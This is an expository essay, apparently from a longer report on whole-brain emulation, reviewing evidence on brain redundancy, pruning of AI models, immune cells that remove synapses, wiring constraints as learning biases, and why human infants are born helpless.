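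People who live with one working hemisphere seem to be even stronger evidence of spare capacity. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after a massive stroke and an operation that left one hemisphere almost entirely nonfunctional. Activity was more closely linked between the seven networks they examined in his other hemisphere than in 20 healthy people. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two children who managed typical daily life after surgeons disconnected the right hemisphere. The networks in their left hemispheres kept their organisation.

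This doesn't show that half the brain is spare. Such a good recovery is unusual. In children who have this surgery, disease has often already badly damaged one hemisphere, so it may have been contributing little. If the right hemisphere takes over language after early damage to the left, that is degeneracy rather than redundancy, and the child may lose some spatial skill as a result. To count as safe, a change must also meet a much higher standard than leaving someone able to manage daily life.

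### Extra connections and learning

Neurons that add little to a brain's present skills may still help it learn new ones. *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits* (Raman, Perez Rotondo and O'Leary, 2019) shows that extra connections can make learning faster and more precise, up to a network size that depends on how noisy the synapses are.

Raman and O'Leary (2018), in a preprint with the same title, simulated this by training "student" networks to copy a "teacher" network with fixed random connections. Even the smallest student could in principle copy the teacher perfectly. With noise in the learning signal, larger students learned faster and ended with smaller errors. When the strength of every synapse also fluctuated at random, performance improved with network size up to a point and then got worse.

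Learning is a little like walking down a mountain in fog while checking the slope only now and then. On bumpy ground, a direction that was downhill at the last check may soon lead uphill. Extra connections make the ground smoother, so an imperfect direction stays useful for longer. But they also add fluctuations. If the network gets feedback every *T* units of time, the square of its overall rate of change is

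*γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃²N/T*.

Here *γ₁* is the useful part of the change, *γ₂* is the part that learning errors and unrelated activity send in the wrong direction, *γ₃* is the fluctuation in each synapse, and *N* is the number of synapses. Suppose *γ₁* is 1, *γ₂* is 2 and *γ₃²/T* is 0.001. The useful part is then 1/6 of the total with 1,000 synapses and 1/105 with 100,000.

Raman and O'Leary calculate that the best size grows without limit as the fluctuations approach zero. A computer can store a synapse's strength without any fluctuation, so an emulation might benefit from more connections than a brain could use, whereas the insurance argument implies the opposite.

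*Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy* reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which each neuron pushes the arm in a random direction. With only a few neurons, most might happen to push left or right, and the model would be slow to correct errors up or down. With many neurons, the directions are spread evenly and learning is as fast as it can be. These results are all theoretical, but they suggest that an emulation with fewer neurons might take much longer to learn a new skill. Ordinary tests would miss this if it still performed all its old skills perfectly.

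### Pruning artificial networks

Engineers often prune trained AI models, deleting parts of them so that they take less computing power to run. This is probably the closest anyone has come to deleting neurons from a finished emulation. The percentage of a model that can be deleted wouldn't carry over to a brain, which has a different structure and its own ways of compensating for losses, but the kinds of failure that deletion causes might.

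Removing a small part of a language model often does little harm. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) tested language models on controlling household devices. Pruning 10% of a model lowered accuracy by less than 0.6% in seven of eight combinations of model and pruning method.

With larger cuts, the choice of which parts to remove matters a great deal. In *REAP the Experts*, Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025) pruned models that contain many "experts", small sub-networks of which only a few are active at a time. They removed half the experts from Kimi-K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. One method removed the experts used least often, and another removed those with the weakest effect on the output when active.

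| Test | Original | Least-used half removed | Weakest half removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 63.1% | 5.6% | 62.4% |
| Fixing real software | 55.4% | 0% | 57.6% |
| Using tools | 66.6% | 21.8% | 56.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 78.0% | 43.9% | 64.3% |

Some of the rarely used experts were evidently vital. The same could be true of neurons that hardly ever fire, since one might belong to a memory a person needs once in ten years.

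Even the better method lowered multiple-choice scores by nearly 14 points, though it left coding ability almost intact. The outcome also depended on the text the researchers used to measure each expert's effect. When they used general web text instead of code, coding accuracy collapsed, in some cases to zero. An operator who decided which neurons to delete by watching an emulation do its job might preserve its professional skills but damage the abilities it uses outside work.

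*You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) found that when a model uses fewer experts at a time, some abilities decline gradually and others suddenly. With six experts instead of eight, one model kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions. With two, it kept 60.4% on knowledge but only 13.5% on mathematics and code, where scores had held steady at first and then fallen sharply. Mathematics and code often require long solutions, which give small errors more chances to build up.

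That can't be the whole explanation, because pruning can also damage basic skills. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha et al., 2026) found that removing certain single layers made models fail at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, even when they only had to give the first piece of the answer. A Llama model that lost a quarter of its layers and was then retrained kept about 90% of its performance on multiple-choice questions, but only 63.4% when it had to write its own answers. Retraining a pruned Llama on mathematics problems raised its score from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the original 79.3%.

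Small models may have less spare capacity. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed two of the sixteen blocks from a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Before any retraining, the model kept 43% of its ability to follow instructions and none of its ability to call other programs correctly.

Pruning can also change how a model behaves while leaving much of its knowledge intact. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, deleted individual connections from models that reason at length before they answer, and tested one of these models on problems it had solved before pruning. As the share of deleted connections rose from 50% to 60%, wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, but responses that never finished rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. At 60%, about four in ten of the unfinished responses on the full test already contained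 the correct answer, but the model kept generating text, often repeating itself. In the smart-home tests, heavy pruning made some models refuse far more requests. An emulation with too few neurons might likewise keep its knowledge but become indecisive or unwilling to act, which its friends would see as a change of character.

### The blood-brain barrier

The brain's defences against infection may seem easier to leave out of a digital brain than its neurons, since no microbe can infect a program. In one of these defences, the blood-brain barrier, the cells lining the brain's blood vessels fit together so tightly that most microbes and large molecules can't pass between them.

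The barrier also keeps the fluid around the neurons stable. Blood contains far more glutamate than this fluid does, and glutamate is the brain's main excitatory transmitter, so a leak could make neurons fire when they shouldn't. Potassium in the blood rises during hard exercise, and extra potassium around a neuron brings it closer to its firing threshold. In an emulation with simulated blood, deleting the barrier would disturb the neurons even with no pathogens to keep out. An emulation without simulated blood could hold these chemicals at fixed levels, but it would still need to deliver hormones such as leptin to the neurons in the right amounts.

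### Immune cells that remove synapses

Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, engulf microbes and dead cells. A group of proteins called complement helps them by sticking to microbes and marking them for immune cells to eat. In 2007 a team led by Beth Stevens and Ben Barres reported that complement also marks synapses in the developing brain. Mice normally lose some of the connections from their eyes as they mature, but mice that lacked the complement protein C1q or C3 kept extra ones. In 2012 Dorothy Schafer, Stevens and their colleagues showed that microglia engulf such synapses. When the researchers silenced one eye, the microglia engulfed more of its connections.

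A young brain makes more synapses than it will keep, and the complement system, a defence against microbes, evidently helps to remove the surplus. Removing too many may be harmful. In 2016 geneticists linked schizophrenia to variants of the C4 gene that make the brain produce more of the complement protein C4. People with schizophrenia tend to have fewer synapses in parts of the cortex, which is consistent with excess pruning, but the genetic link doesn't prove that excess pruning causes the illness.

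Researchers disagree about how essential microglia are. A study published in 2025 found largely normal synapses in the cortex and thalamus of mice that had developed without microglia. Astrocytes, another type of support cell, also engulf synapses and might have done the pruning instead, in which case pruning is itself an example of degeneracy.

An emulation made from an adult's brain would already have been through most of this pruning, but some seems to continue in adulthood. In 2020 researchers in China found that adult mice forgot a learned fear more slowly when their microglia were removed or complement was blocked. An operator who left microglia out of an emulation because it had no infections to fight might therefore interfere with forgetting. Some people would be glad to remember more, but someone recovering from a frightening experience might not be.

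The number of synapses could also grow without limit. If an emulation grew new synapses equal to 1% of the total each month and removed none, the total would double in just under six years. Its neurons would excite each other more and more, and the computer would need increasing amounts of memory.

Other immune molecules also have functions outside immunity. When neurons stay quiet for days, they normally strengthen their synapses to compensate. In 2006 David Stellwagen and Robert Malenka found that this strengthening failed in cultured neurons when the surrounding support cells couldn't make TNF, a protein that also drives inflammation. An emulation that lacked TNF might be less able to adjust after an operator changed its firing rates.

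An emulation could keep these functions without simulating microglia. A program could delete synapses by a different rule, as long as it removed much the same ones as microglia would. Inactivity and complement both make a synapse more likely to be removed, but researchers can't yet predict which synapses a particular brain will lose.

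## Limited space and wiring as aids to learning

The skull has far too little room for every neuron to connect to every other one. Some researchers think this shortage helps brains learn, because it favours simple, well-organised wiring. If they are right, an emulation with unlimited room for connections could lose this aid to learning.

### Space for wires

The human cortex contains about 16 billion neurons. If a separate fibre 0.3 micrometres wide and 5 centimetres long ran from each neuron to every other, the 2.6 × 10^20 fibres would fill about 900,000 cubic metres. An adult skull holds little more than a thousandth of a cubic metre. Real neurons usually connect to only thousands of others, but the wiring still takes up most of the space. In mice, axons and dendrites (the branches that receive signals) fill about three fifths of the cortex's grey matter.

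The problem gets worse as brains grow. If a brain had twice as many neurons and each still connected to the same share of the others, it would need four times as many connections. Many of them would also be longer, and fast axons take up extra room.

More than a century ago, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested that the layout of the nervous system saves space and material. The modern version of his idea, the wiring economy hypothesis, holds that neurons that communicate a lot tend to sit close together. This would favour modules, which are groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few outside it. It would also favour maps like those in the visual cortex, where neurons that respond to neighbouring points in a scene lie next to each other. Detecting an edge requires comparing neighbouring points, so this arrangement keeps the connections short.

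### Brains with more wire than they need

Rearranging a brain's parts could shorten its connections, which suggests that saving wire isn't the only thing that matters in how they are arranged. In *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) studied 95 areas of the macaque cortex and the 2,402 known connections between them. Their program swapped the positions of areas, three at a time, while keeping every connection, and found a layout with 32% less wire. For 277 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, the saving was 48%.

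Some of these swaps would be impossible in a real brain, because a small area cannot take the place of one more than twenty times its size. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas of nearly equal size, they could still save 12.5%.

The extra wire comes from long connections. More than a tenth of the macaque's connections join areas over 40 millimetres apart, when the greatest possible distance is 69. To see what these connections achieve, Kaiser and Hilgetag kept the areas in place and rewired them, connecting neighbours wherever possible. This used up to 90% less wire, but signals had to pass through more areas. If six areas lie in a row, each a centimetre from the next, connecting neighbours takes 5 centimetres of wire, and a signal takes five steps to travel from one end to the other. Adding a direct connection between the ends doubles the wire but reduces the journey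 to one step.

The real networks came close to the smallest possible number of steps, but so did randomly connected networks, so this is weak evidence that evolution selected for short paths. It does show that a brain would lose these short paths if it used as little wire as possible.

The human brain also has more wire than it needs. Hayward, Huo and colleagues (2023), in *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics*, rearranged 82 regions in scans of 280 young adults and shortened the wiring in every case, by 21.6% on average. The saving fell to 3.4% when only regions of similar volume could swap, so the real layout may be close to the best that is physically possible. The researchers also simulated rhythms in each region. In 78% of people, the shorter layout made the regions' synchrony vary less over time. They regard this as a disadvantage because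 such variation may help people switch between tasks, but they didn't test the simulated brains on any task.

The need to save wire therefore seems to have only partly determined the brain's layout. Removing the limit on wiring length made the model of the fly's brain more accurate, but that experiment did not test whether a penalty on wiring could improve learning.

### A penalty on length during training

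Many different sets of connections can fit the same experience equally well. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system favour some of these sets over others. If the bias favours sets that also work in new situations, the system generalises better. Limited wiring could act as such a bias.

Researchers can give an artificial network a similar limit by assigning each unit a position in an imaginary space. At each step of training, the program measures the network's errors on a task and adds up the strengths of its connections, counting long ones for more. It then adjusts every connection slightly to reduce

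*total loss = task error + γ × Σ|w|d*,

where *w* is the strength of a connection, *d* is its length and *γ* sets how much wire matters compared with errors.

Suppose a unit can get the same signal from a neighbour at distance 1 or from a unit at distance 4, and its output is correct when the two connection strengths add up to 1. Strengths of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 1 all give the correct output. Their penalties are *γ*, *2.5γ* and *4γ*, so training removes the distant connection. An ordinary penalty on strength alone would be the same for all three, so the result would depend on chance.

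A long connection can survive if it does something no short one can. If only the distant unit has the signal, and the task error is the square of the shortfall, the total loss is *(1 − w)² + 4γw*, which is lowest when *w = 1 − 2γ*. With *γ* at 0.1, the connection settles at a strength of 0.8. With *γ* at 0.5 or more, it disappears and the network never learns the task. A bias towards short wires can therefore help or harm, depending on its strength and on the task.

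Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues used this approach in 2023 with recurrent networks, in which activity can circulate among the units. According to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023), the physical constraints led their system to develop some key characteristics and tactics of human brains. The networks became modular, many of their units responded to combinations of information, and their activity formed patterns in space.

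Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, extended the work to spiking networks. They placed 100 units in a five-by-five-by-four box and penalised both connection length and strong connections between units that could already exchange signals easily by other routes. For comparison, they trained networks with a penalty on connection strength alone. One task was to remember a location on a grid and then choose the closer of two options. The spiking networks had to recognise spoken digits in English and German.

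On both tasks, the networks with positions in space became more modular than the others. Their connection strengths were also more concentrated, with a few strong connections and many weak ones. In the example networks that Sheeran and colleagues analysed, longer connections tended to be weaker only when training penalised length. This partly follows from the method, since the penalty applied directly to long connections.

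These results show that the constraints made the networks more like brains, but not that they improved performance on the tasks. Sheeran and colleagues analysed networks that had reached a minimum accuracy, over 90% for the grid task and over 45% for the digits, where guessing would score 5%. They compared how the trained networks were organised, and didn't claim that the spatial ones learned better.

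*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* (2026) reports that the physical layout of the brain gave recurrent networks an advantage in learning a cognitive task. Only networks laid out in the true arrangement of brain regions predicted real brain activity. The influence of geometry appeared first, then partly faded as the networks learned the task. If brains develop in a similar way, the constraint might matter most at the beginning.

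### Evolving networks with a cost for connections

The best evidence that a wiring cost can improve performance comes from simulated evolution. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) gave small networks an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects, and for each of the 256 possible images, a network had to report whether both sides contained an object. Over 25,000 generations, the most successful networks had the most offspring, each with random changes to its connections.

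Clune and colleagues ran two versions of the experiment 50 times each. In one, selection favoured only accuracy, and in the other it also favoured less wire, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of the connections. The amount of wire affected selection only a quarter of the time, so accuracy mattered more.

They scored modularity as the share of connections inside modules minus the share expected by chance. In a network with two equal modules, half the connections would fall inside modules by chance, so a score of 0.42 would mean that 92% were inside, and 0.18 would mean 68%.

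| | Accuracy only | Accuracy and less wire |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy on the original task | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to switch from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to switch from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The figures are medians, except for the share of runs with separate modules. For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues used only networks that had already mastered the first task, so the faster switching is not due to a better start.

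Here the wiring cost clearly helped evolution find a perfectly accurate network, even though it added a second demand. But such networks existed at every level of modularity, including some with a lot of wire, so perfect accuracy was possible without the cost. The networks with less wire also had fewer units and connections to adjust. The task suited modules, too, because a network could deal with each side separately and then combine the answers, and the new task combined the same two parts differently.

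When Clune and colleagues penalized only the number of connections, not their length, modularity and accuracy were still higher than with no penalty. This matters for an emulation because a computer removes the penalty on length but still limits the number of connections.

Later experiments showed related benefits. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that even on hierarchical tasks, networks evolved hierarchies, in which modules contain smaller modules, only when selection penalized connections. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015) is closer to how a single animal learns, because its networks could change their connections during their lives. Those that had evolved with a penalty on connections learned new skills faster and forgot fewer old ones. Like sparse activity, modules can reduce interference.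 They do so by confining changes to one part of a network.

The need to save wiring may not be the main reason real brains have modules. Modules might also evolve because the same small problems keep recurring in new combinations, or because gene duplication produces repeated parts. Penalizing wiring also does not always produce modules by itself. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025) points out that two studies of spatial networks needed a further restriction or training technique to produce modules.

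### Maps in the visual cortex

Limited wiring might also explain why the visual cortex contains maps. Neurons that prefer lines of a similar tilt lie close together, and neurons that respond to faces or to places form their own clusters. In *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization* (2024), Margalit, Lee and colleagues trained an image-recognition network with units arranged on flat sheets, like neurons in the cortex. Margalit's dissertation, *A unified model of the structure and function of primate visual cortex*, describes how the network had to perform a difficult visual task while neighbouring units had to respond in similar ways. The requirement for similar responses stands in for short wiring, since neurons with similar responses often need to communicate.

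The network's early layers developed an orderly map of the tilts their units responded to most, and its later layers developed separate patches for categories such as faces. It matched the brain better when it learned from unlabelled images than when it learned to name objects. Its responses were also more like the brain's because they varied in fewer independent ways than those of networks trained without the spatial objective.

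The researchers describe the result as a balance between performance and the length of the connections between areas. The maps therefore look more like a way to save wiring than a way to see better. An emulation would not need to keep similar neurons together to save space, but it would have no reason to rearrange them either, because moving a neuron in the program without changing its connections or delays would not affect what the emulation sees.

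This explanation doesn't cover every map. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (2025) tested the same type of network on two neighbouring regions of the brain. The network reproduced one region's division between living and non-living things, but not the other region's arrangement of objects by what people can do with them. The second map might depend on movement, which a network trained only on pictures never learns about.

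### Saving energy and restricting signals

Other physical limits may shape what a brain learns in the same way as limited wiring. In 2022 Abdullahi Ali and colleagues trained recurrent networks only to save energy, measured by the total input to their units, while showing them handwritten digits in a predictable order. The networks learned to predict the next digit and cancel the expected part of the image with inhibition, so that mainly surprises caused activity. Neuroscientists call this predictive coding, and many think the brain does it. *Dynamics of specialization* cites such work as a good example of how physical constraints can explain what a network does.

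The networks learned to predict only because their energy was limited, so the limit did more than make them resemble a brain. But Ali and colleagues didn't show that the networks became better at recognising digits. In an emulation, connections that already make predictions would keep making them after energy stopped being scarce. The pressure to learn new predictions might disappear, though, if in the brain it comes from the need to save energy and not from some other benefit of prediction.

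In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that a few simple limits explain much of how individual neurons behave. They stress that energy is limited and that firing rates can't fall below zero. Together, these limits can lead each neuron to represent one thing instead of a mixture.

Suppose two neurons represent an object's horizontal and vertical position, each of which varies between −1 and 1. If each neuron represents one position, adding a background rate of 1 to both keeps their firing rates from going negative, and the average total rate is 2. If one neuron instead represents the sum of the positions divided by √2 and the other represents the difference divided by √2, the values can fall to −1.41, so each neuron needs a background rate of 1.41 and the average total rate is 2.83. The second code contains the same information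 as the first but takes 41% more activity.

The result depends on the network's inputs. If the object never appears near a corner, so that its two distances from the centre never add up to more than 1, the mixed values never fall below −0.71. The mixed code then needs an average total of only 1.41, while the separate code still needs 2. Whittington and Dorrell likewise report that separate neurons emerge only for some kinds of input.

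In this example, the limit makes neurons easier to interpret and makes them use less energy, but it doesn't make them more accurate. Separate representations might still help later learning if a new task needs only one of them. Whittington and Dorrell admit that their general thesis is "a long way from substantiated", partly because nobody knows exactly what many brain areas compute.

Most neurons are also restricted to either exciting all their targets or inhibiting all of them, a rule called Dale's principle. Units in artificial networks can usually do both. Earlier attempts to impose the rule often made networks learn worse. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, got better results by letting each unit switch between exciting and inhibiting during training and by choosing its starting connections differently.

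The network matched an ordinary one on 20 mental tasks, with sparser and more modular connections. When it learned four tasks one after another, it forgot less than the ordinary network. It also scored higher at landing a simulated spacecraft and controlling a running robot. This is an improvement in learning, but the network could switch between excitation and inhibition, which biological neurons rarely do. The poor results of earlier versions suggest that copying the biological restriction exactly would not have been enough.

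Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026), in *Constrained Hebbian learning supports efficient representational allocation under structural constraints*, found a saving but no gain in accuracy. They used a learning rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together, makes the connections compete and keeps every strength positive. Their networks had about 10% of the possible connections and classified video clips from features that other AI models had extracted. They measured how many bits of information about its input a network kept for each bit that helped it choose the right category, so a lower score is better. A network that kept 12 bits to provide 4 useful ones would score 3.

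The constrained rule usually scored lower than standard training on equally sparse networks, but it was slightly less accurate on some sets of videos, which the researchers describe as a trade-off. In shallow networks, standard training scored about the same as the constrained rule once it also had to keep connections positive, so much of the saving may come from that restriction rather than the learning rule.

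### Removing the limit after learning

An emulation of a mature brain would start with the modules, maps and predictions that the brain had already learned, because they are stored in its connections.

The earlier example with the near and distant units shows why removing a limit would not disturb the connections at once. Suppose training with a very small penalty has given the near connection a strength of almost exactly 1 and the distant one a strength of 0. If an operator then removes the penalty, the learning rule barely changes either strength, because the task error is already close to zero.

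The difference appears when the network learns a new task that requires the strengths to add up to 2. Both connections carry the same signal, so without a penalty the learning rule strengthens them equally and they end at about 1.5 and 0.5. With the penalty, they end at almost 2 and 0. As with shorter delays, the effect on an emulation might be gradual, with its tidy organisation fading over years of learning.

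That might not be bad, because the distant connection gives the network a second source for the signal if the near one fails. But with enough new connections, changes in one part of the brain could disturb more of the other parts. This might reduce the advantage modular networks have in learning new tasks without forgetting old ones.

Limits on growth may also keep a brain from learning coincidences. In an adult, a new synapse usually forms where an axon already passes close to a dendrite, and new long axons hardly ever grow. Suppose an operator let any two neurons in an emulation connect if they often fired together, and one in a million unrelated pairs often fired together by chance. A neuron with 10,000 others within reach would have about a 1% chance of forming a false connection. If it could connect to all 86 billion neurons, it would form about 86,000 false connections, far more than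 the total number of synapses most neurons have.

A faithful emulation wouldn't have this problem at first. If it includes the growth of new synapses, its builders will probably copy the rule that synapses form only between close neighbours. The rule would then be a few lines of code and would apply until somebody changed it. An emulation of a child would depend on such rules much more, because more of its wiring would still be developing.

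None of the experiments on wiring penalties shows how much harm it would do to remove the penalty later. Clune and colleagues kept the penalty in place when their networks switched tasks, so the networks could have adapted quickly because of the modules they already had, the continuing penalty, or both. A better test would be to train networks with a wiring penalty, remove it from half of them, and then teach all of them several new tasks. If both halves learned and remembered equally well, the benefit would come from the existing structure. If the half without the penalty gradually fell behind, later learning would need the penalty too.

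### Supplying the bias in software

Even if later learning needs such a limit, an emulation could have it without a shortage of space. The artificial networks in these experiments had no physical wires to shorten. Their designers chose a penalty and the program calculated it, so the bias can exist without the physical constraint that produced it in animals.

An emulation could use a simple local version of the penalty, even though it doesn't learn by reducing one overall error. In training, the penalty pulls each connection's strength towards zero at a steady rate proportional to the connection's length, and a program could weaken every synapse in the same way. To find the lengths, it would need three coordinates for each neuron. At four bytes per coordinate, the coordinates of 86 billion neurons would take about 1 terabyte, which is little compared with the 86 terabytes or more that Schons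 estimates for the whole emulation.

A long connection that holds a rarely used memory might get too little activity to offset the rule's steady weakening, and the memory would fade. The operator could avoid this by applying the rule only to new synapses.

An operator could also apply a software rule more selectively than physical limits allow, by exempting the long connections that shorten processing paths or relaxing the rule for one skill at a time. Such flexibility can be useful. Wang and colleagues' network did better partly because it followed Dale's principle less strictly than a brain does.

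It is hard to know which bias to supply. In a brain, a longer axon takes more space, material and energy, and usually adds delay, so evolution worked under all these constraints at once. A designer who replaces them with a single penalty might leave out the one that helped learning. The right strength for the penalty is also uncertain, and one that is too strong can prevent learning altogether. For a mature emulation, it would be safer to keep the copied rules for growing synapses and relax them gradually than to remove them and try to invent a substitute.

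Communication between chips is slow, so a digital brain would also face a weaker form of the biological limit on wiring. Engineers would want to put neurons that communicate a lot on the same chip, which is easier if the brain is modular. Every connection an operator added between distant modules would increase the traffic between chips.

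## Birth, helpless infants and the length of childhood

Human newborns can't sit up or crawl, and people take longer to grow up than any other primate. The evidence is weak for the popular explanation that babies are born early because the mother's pelvis is too narrow for a more mature baby's head, though many researchers still think the pelvis is a compromise between childbirth and its other functions. If babies are born early for this reason, part of childhood makes up for it, and an emulation, which has no such limit on head size, might do without that part. But the timing of birth explains little about why childhood lasts so long.

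### Washburn's argument

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn gave this explanation its name, the obstetrical dilemma. With the conclusion about childhood that people often draw from it, the argument goes like this:

1. Walking upright favoured a pelvis that left less room for the birth canal.
2. Brains grew, so babies' heads got bigger.
3. Mothers therefore gave birth at an earlier stage of the baby's development.
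4. Babies are therefore helpless and need a long childhood to finish developing.

The first two steps could be true even if the last two are false. *The obstetrical dilemma hypothesis* (Haeusler, Grunstra and colleagues, 2021) defends the dilemma partly for this reason. Researchers now use the term "obstetrical dilemma" for several separate ideas, and evidence against one is no reason to reject them all.

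Childbirth was dangerous enough for selection to act on it. Haeusler and colleagues report that among the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, about one birth in 150 killed the mother. Obstructed labour, in which the baby gets stuck, directly causes an estimated 8% to 17% of mothers' deaths in childbirth.

### What keeps the birth canal narrow

Washburn was thinking mainly of the distance from front to back. Relative to body size, the opening at the top of a woman's birth canal is 61% as long from front to back as a chimpanzee's, but 93% as wide. Later researchers concentrated on width. When someone lifts one foot, muscles at the side of the other hip keep the body level. In a simple mechanical model, a wider pelvis makes those muscles work harder.

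*Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) challenged this model. In 15 men and women who walked and ran in a laboratory, pelvis width did not predict how much leverage the hip muscles had to overcome. Most earlier studies had also found that women use no more energy than men to walk, although their hips are farther apart.

But men and women differ in many other ways that affect walking, so comparing their averages cannot isolate the effect of the pelvis, as *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) points out. The paper also reanalysed another team's simulations of 23 women and found that wider hips slightly raised the energy the hip muscles used.

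Katya Stansfield's team changed only the pelvis in a computer model of the body. Changing its width by 20% altered the energy needed for walking by only about 1%, but altered the work of the muscles at the side of the hip by about 10%, according to *Did energy costs of walking limit the evolution of a larger human birth canal?* (2026), a summary by KLI, an Austrian institute for research on evolution. A wider pelvis might therefore have tired people on long journeys even though it hardly affected how much food they needed.

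Walking may not be the main limit on the width of the birth canal. The pelvic floor, a sheet of muscle and other tissue across the bottom of the pelvis, supports the organs above it, and a larger opening is harder to span. KLI's *Fresh insights on the Obstetrical Dilemma* (2025) describes a genetic study by Xu and colleagues, who measured the pelvis in scans of more than 30,000 people. They linked the width of the birth canal to the health of the pelvic floor, but found no link between the proportions of the pelvis and the length of pregnancy. KLI's *Human evolution and the obstetrical dilemma* (2026) reports further clinical and modelling evidence that wider birth canals are associated with more prolapse and incontinence. But these disorders have many causes, and Grunstra and colleagues call the size of the pelvis a minor one.

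Even a minor disadvantage to a wide birth canal can keep birth risky, because a slightly wide canal does a little harm while a slightly narrow one can be fatal. Suppose the average canal has *m* standard deviations of room to spare, each of which lowers reproductive success by 2% through damage to the pelvic floor, and that a birth fails whenever the head does not fit. If *m* is 2, about 2.3% of births fail and the total loss of reproductive success is 6.3%. If *m* is 3, only 0.1% fail, but the total loss is still 6.1%. The loss is smallest, at 5.6%, when *m* is about 2.45, and 0.7% of births still fail. Grunstra and colleagues use this kind of model, called a cliff-edge model, to explain why selection has not eliminated obstructed labour.

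The first step of Washburn's argument therefore holds in a modified form. The birth canal does seem to be a compromise, but walking is only one of the things that limit its size.

### Tight births in other animals

If a tight fit forced mothers to give birth early, other species with a tight fit should also have immature babies. In *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) compared newborns' head size with the mother's pelvic opening in 29 primate species. Earlier comparisons used measurements designed for human obstetrics, which overestimated the space in other primates.

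Among apes, humans had the tightest fit between the newborn's head and the mother's pelvis, but several monkeys and bushbabies had a tighter one. In squirrel monkeys, the newborn's head was larger than the pelvic opening. The mothers can still give birth because their ligaments loosen and their hip bones separate during labour, which doubles the area of the opening. Even so, 34% of the infants in one captive colony died within 100 days.

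Despite this danger, squirrel monkeys have unusually large newborns rather than small, undeveloped ones. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues suggest that larger, more mature babies survive well enough later to make up for the risk at birth. Grunstra (2026), in *Humans are not unique*, found a similar pattern across placental mammals: babies too big for the birth canal are particularly common in species with large, well-developed young. A tight fit therefore doesn't have to lead to an earlier birth.

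Researchers still disagree about how tight the birth canal is in other apes. Nicole Webb's team simulated birth in chimpanzees and found the fit as tight as in humans, according to the University of Zurich's *Birth*. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues found much more room, and think the results differ because Webb's team measured lower in the birth canal, where the bones at the back may move during labour and make more space.

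### Whether human babies come early

A newborn human's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% in a chimpanzee. This is the usual evidence that human babies are born early, but the percentage depends as much on the size of the adult brain as on the size of the newborn's. A newborn brain of 370 cubic centimetres is 28% of the size of an adult brain of 1,300. If the adult brain were 900, the same newborn brain would be 41% of its size.

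Dunsworth and colleagues instead compared pregnancy length and newborn brain size with the mother's body size. They found that human pregnancy is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the same weight, and that the newborn's brain is also larger than expected. Some other studies find human pregnancy about as long as expected or a little shorter. Grunstra and colleagues, who defend the obstetrical dilemma, also accept that evolution has not shortened human pregnancy.

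Dunsworth and colleagues also calculated how much wider the pelvis would have to be for a baby to be born with 40% of its adult brain size. Assuming a newborn brain of 640 cubic centimetres, they found that the pelvis would need to be less than 3 centimetres wider, which is within the range of variation among women today. The estimate is generous, since 640 is 40% of 1,600 cubic centimetres, which is larger than most adult brains.

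Brain size is only a rough measure of maturity. In *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context*, Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues (2023) used a scale that orders the steps of brain development as they happen across mammals, from 0 for the earliest to 1 for the latest. Humans are at 0.695 at birth and the other great apes are at 0.728 to 0.756. Human babies are therefore slightly less mature, but a pregnancy of 10.7 months would make up the difference, rather than the 18 to 21 months given by an older and still popular estimate.

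The difference arises because a larger brain takes longer to build. Gómez-Robles and colleagues estimate that only 13 of 215 developmental events moved from before birth to after it during human evolution. Twelve are the start of myelination in some part of the brain, and the other is the start of a critical period for vision, a limited time when experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect. Because activity affects myelin, the shift in myelination may give a baby's experience more influence over how fast its axons conduct.

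Newborn humans are not much more helpless than newborn chimpanzees. On a standard examination of 25 traits, including attention and coping, captive chimpanzees in their first month differed from human babies only in muscle tone. Young chimpanzees sit, stand and walk sooner, but much of that may be due to their greater strength.

### An energy limit on pregnancy

If the pelvis doesn't set the timing of birth, the mother's energy supply might. Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that a pregnant woman can't keep using energy at more than about 2.1 times her non-pregnant resting rate. The fetus needs more energy every week, and in their account labour begins when it needs more than she can supply.

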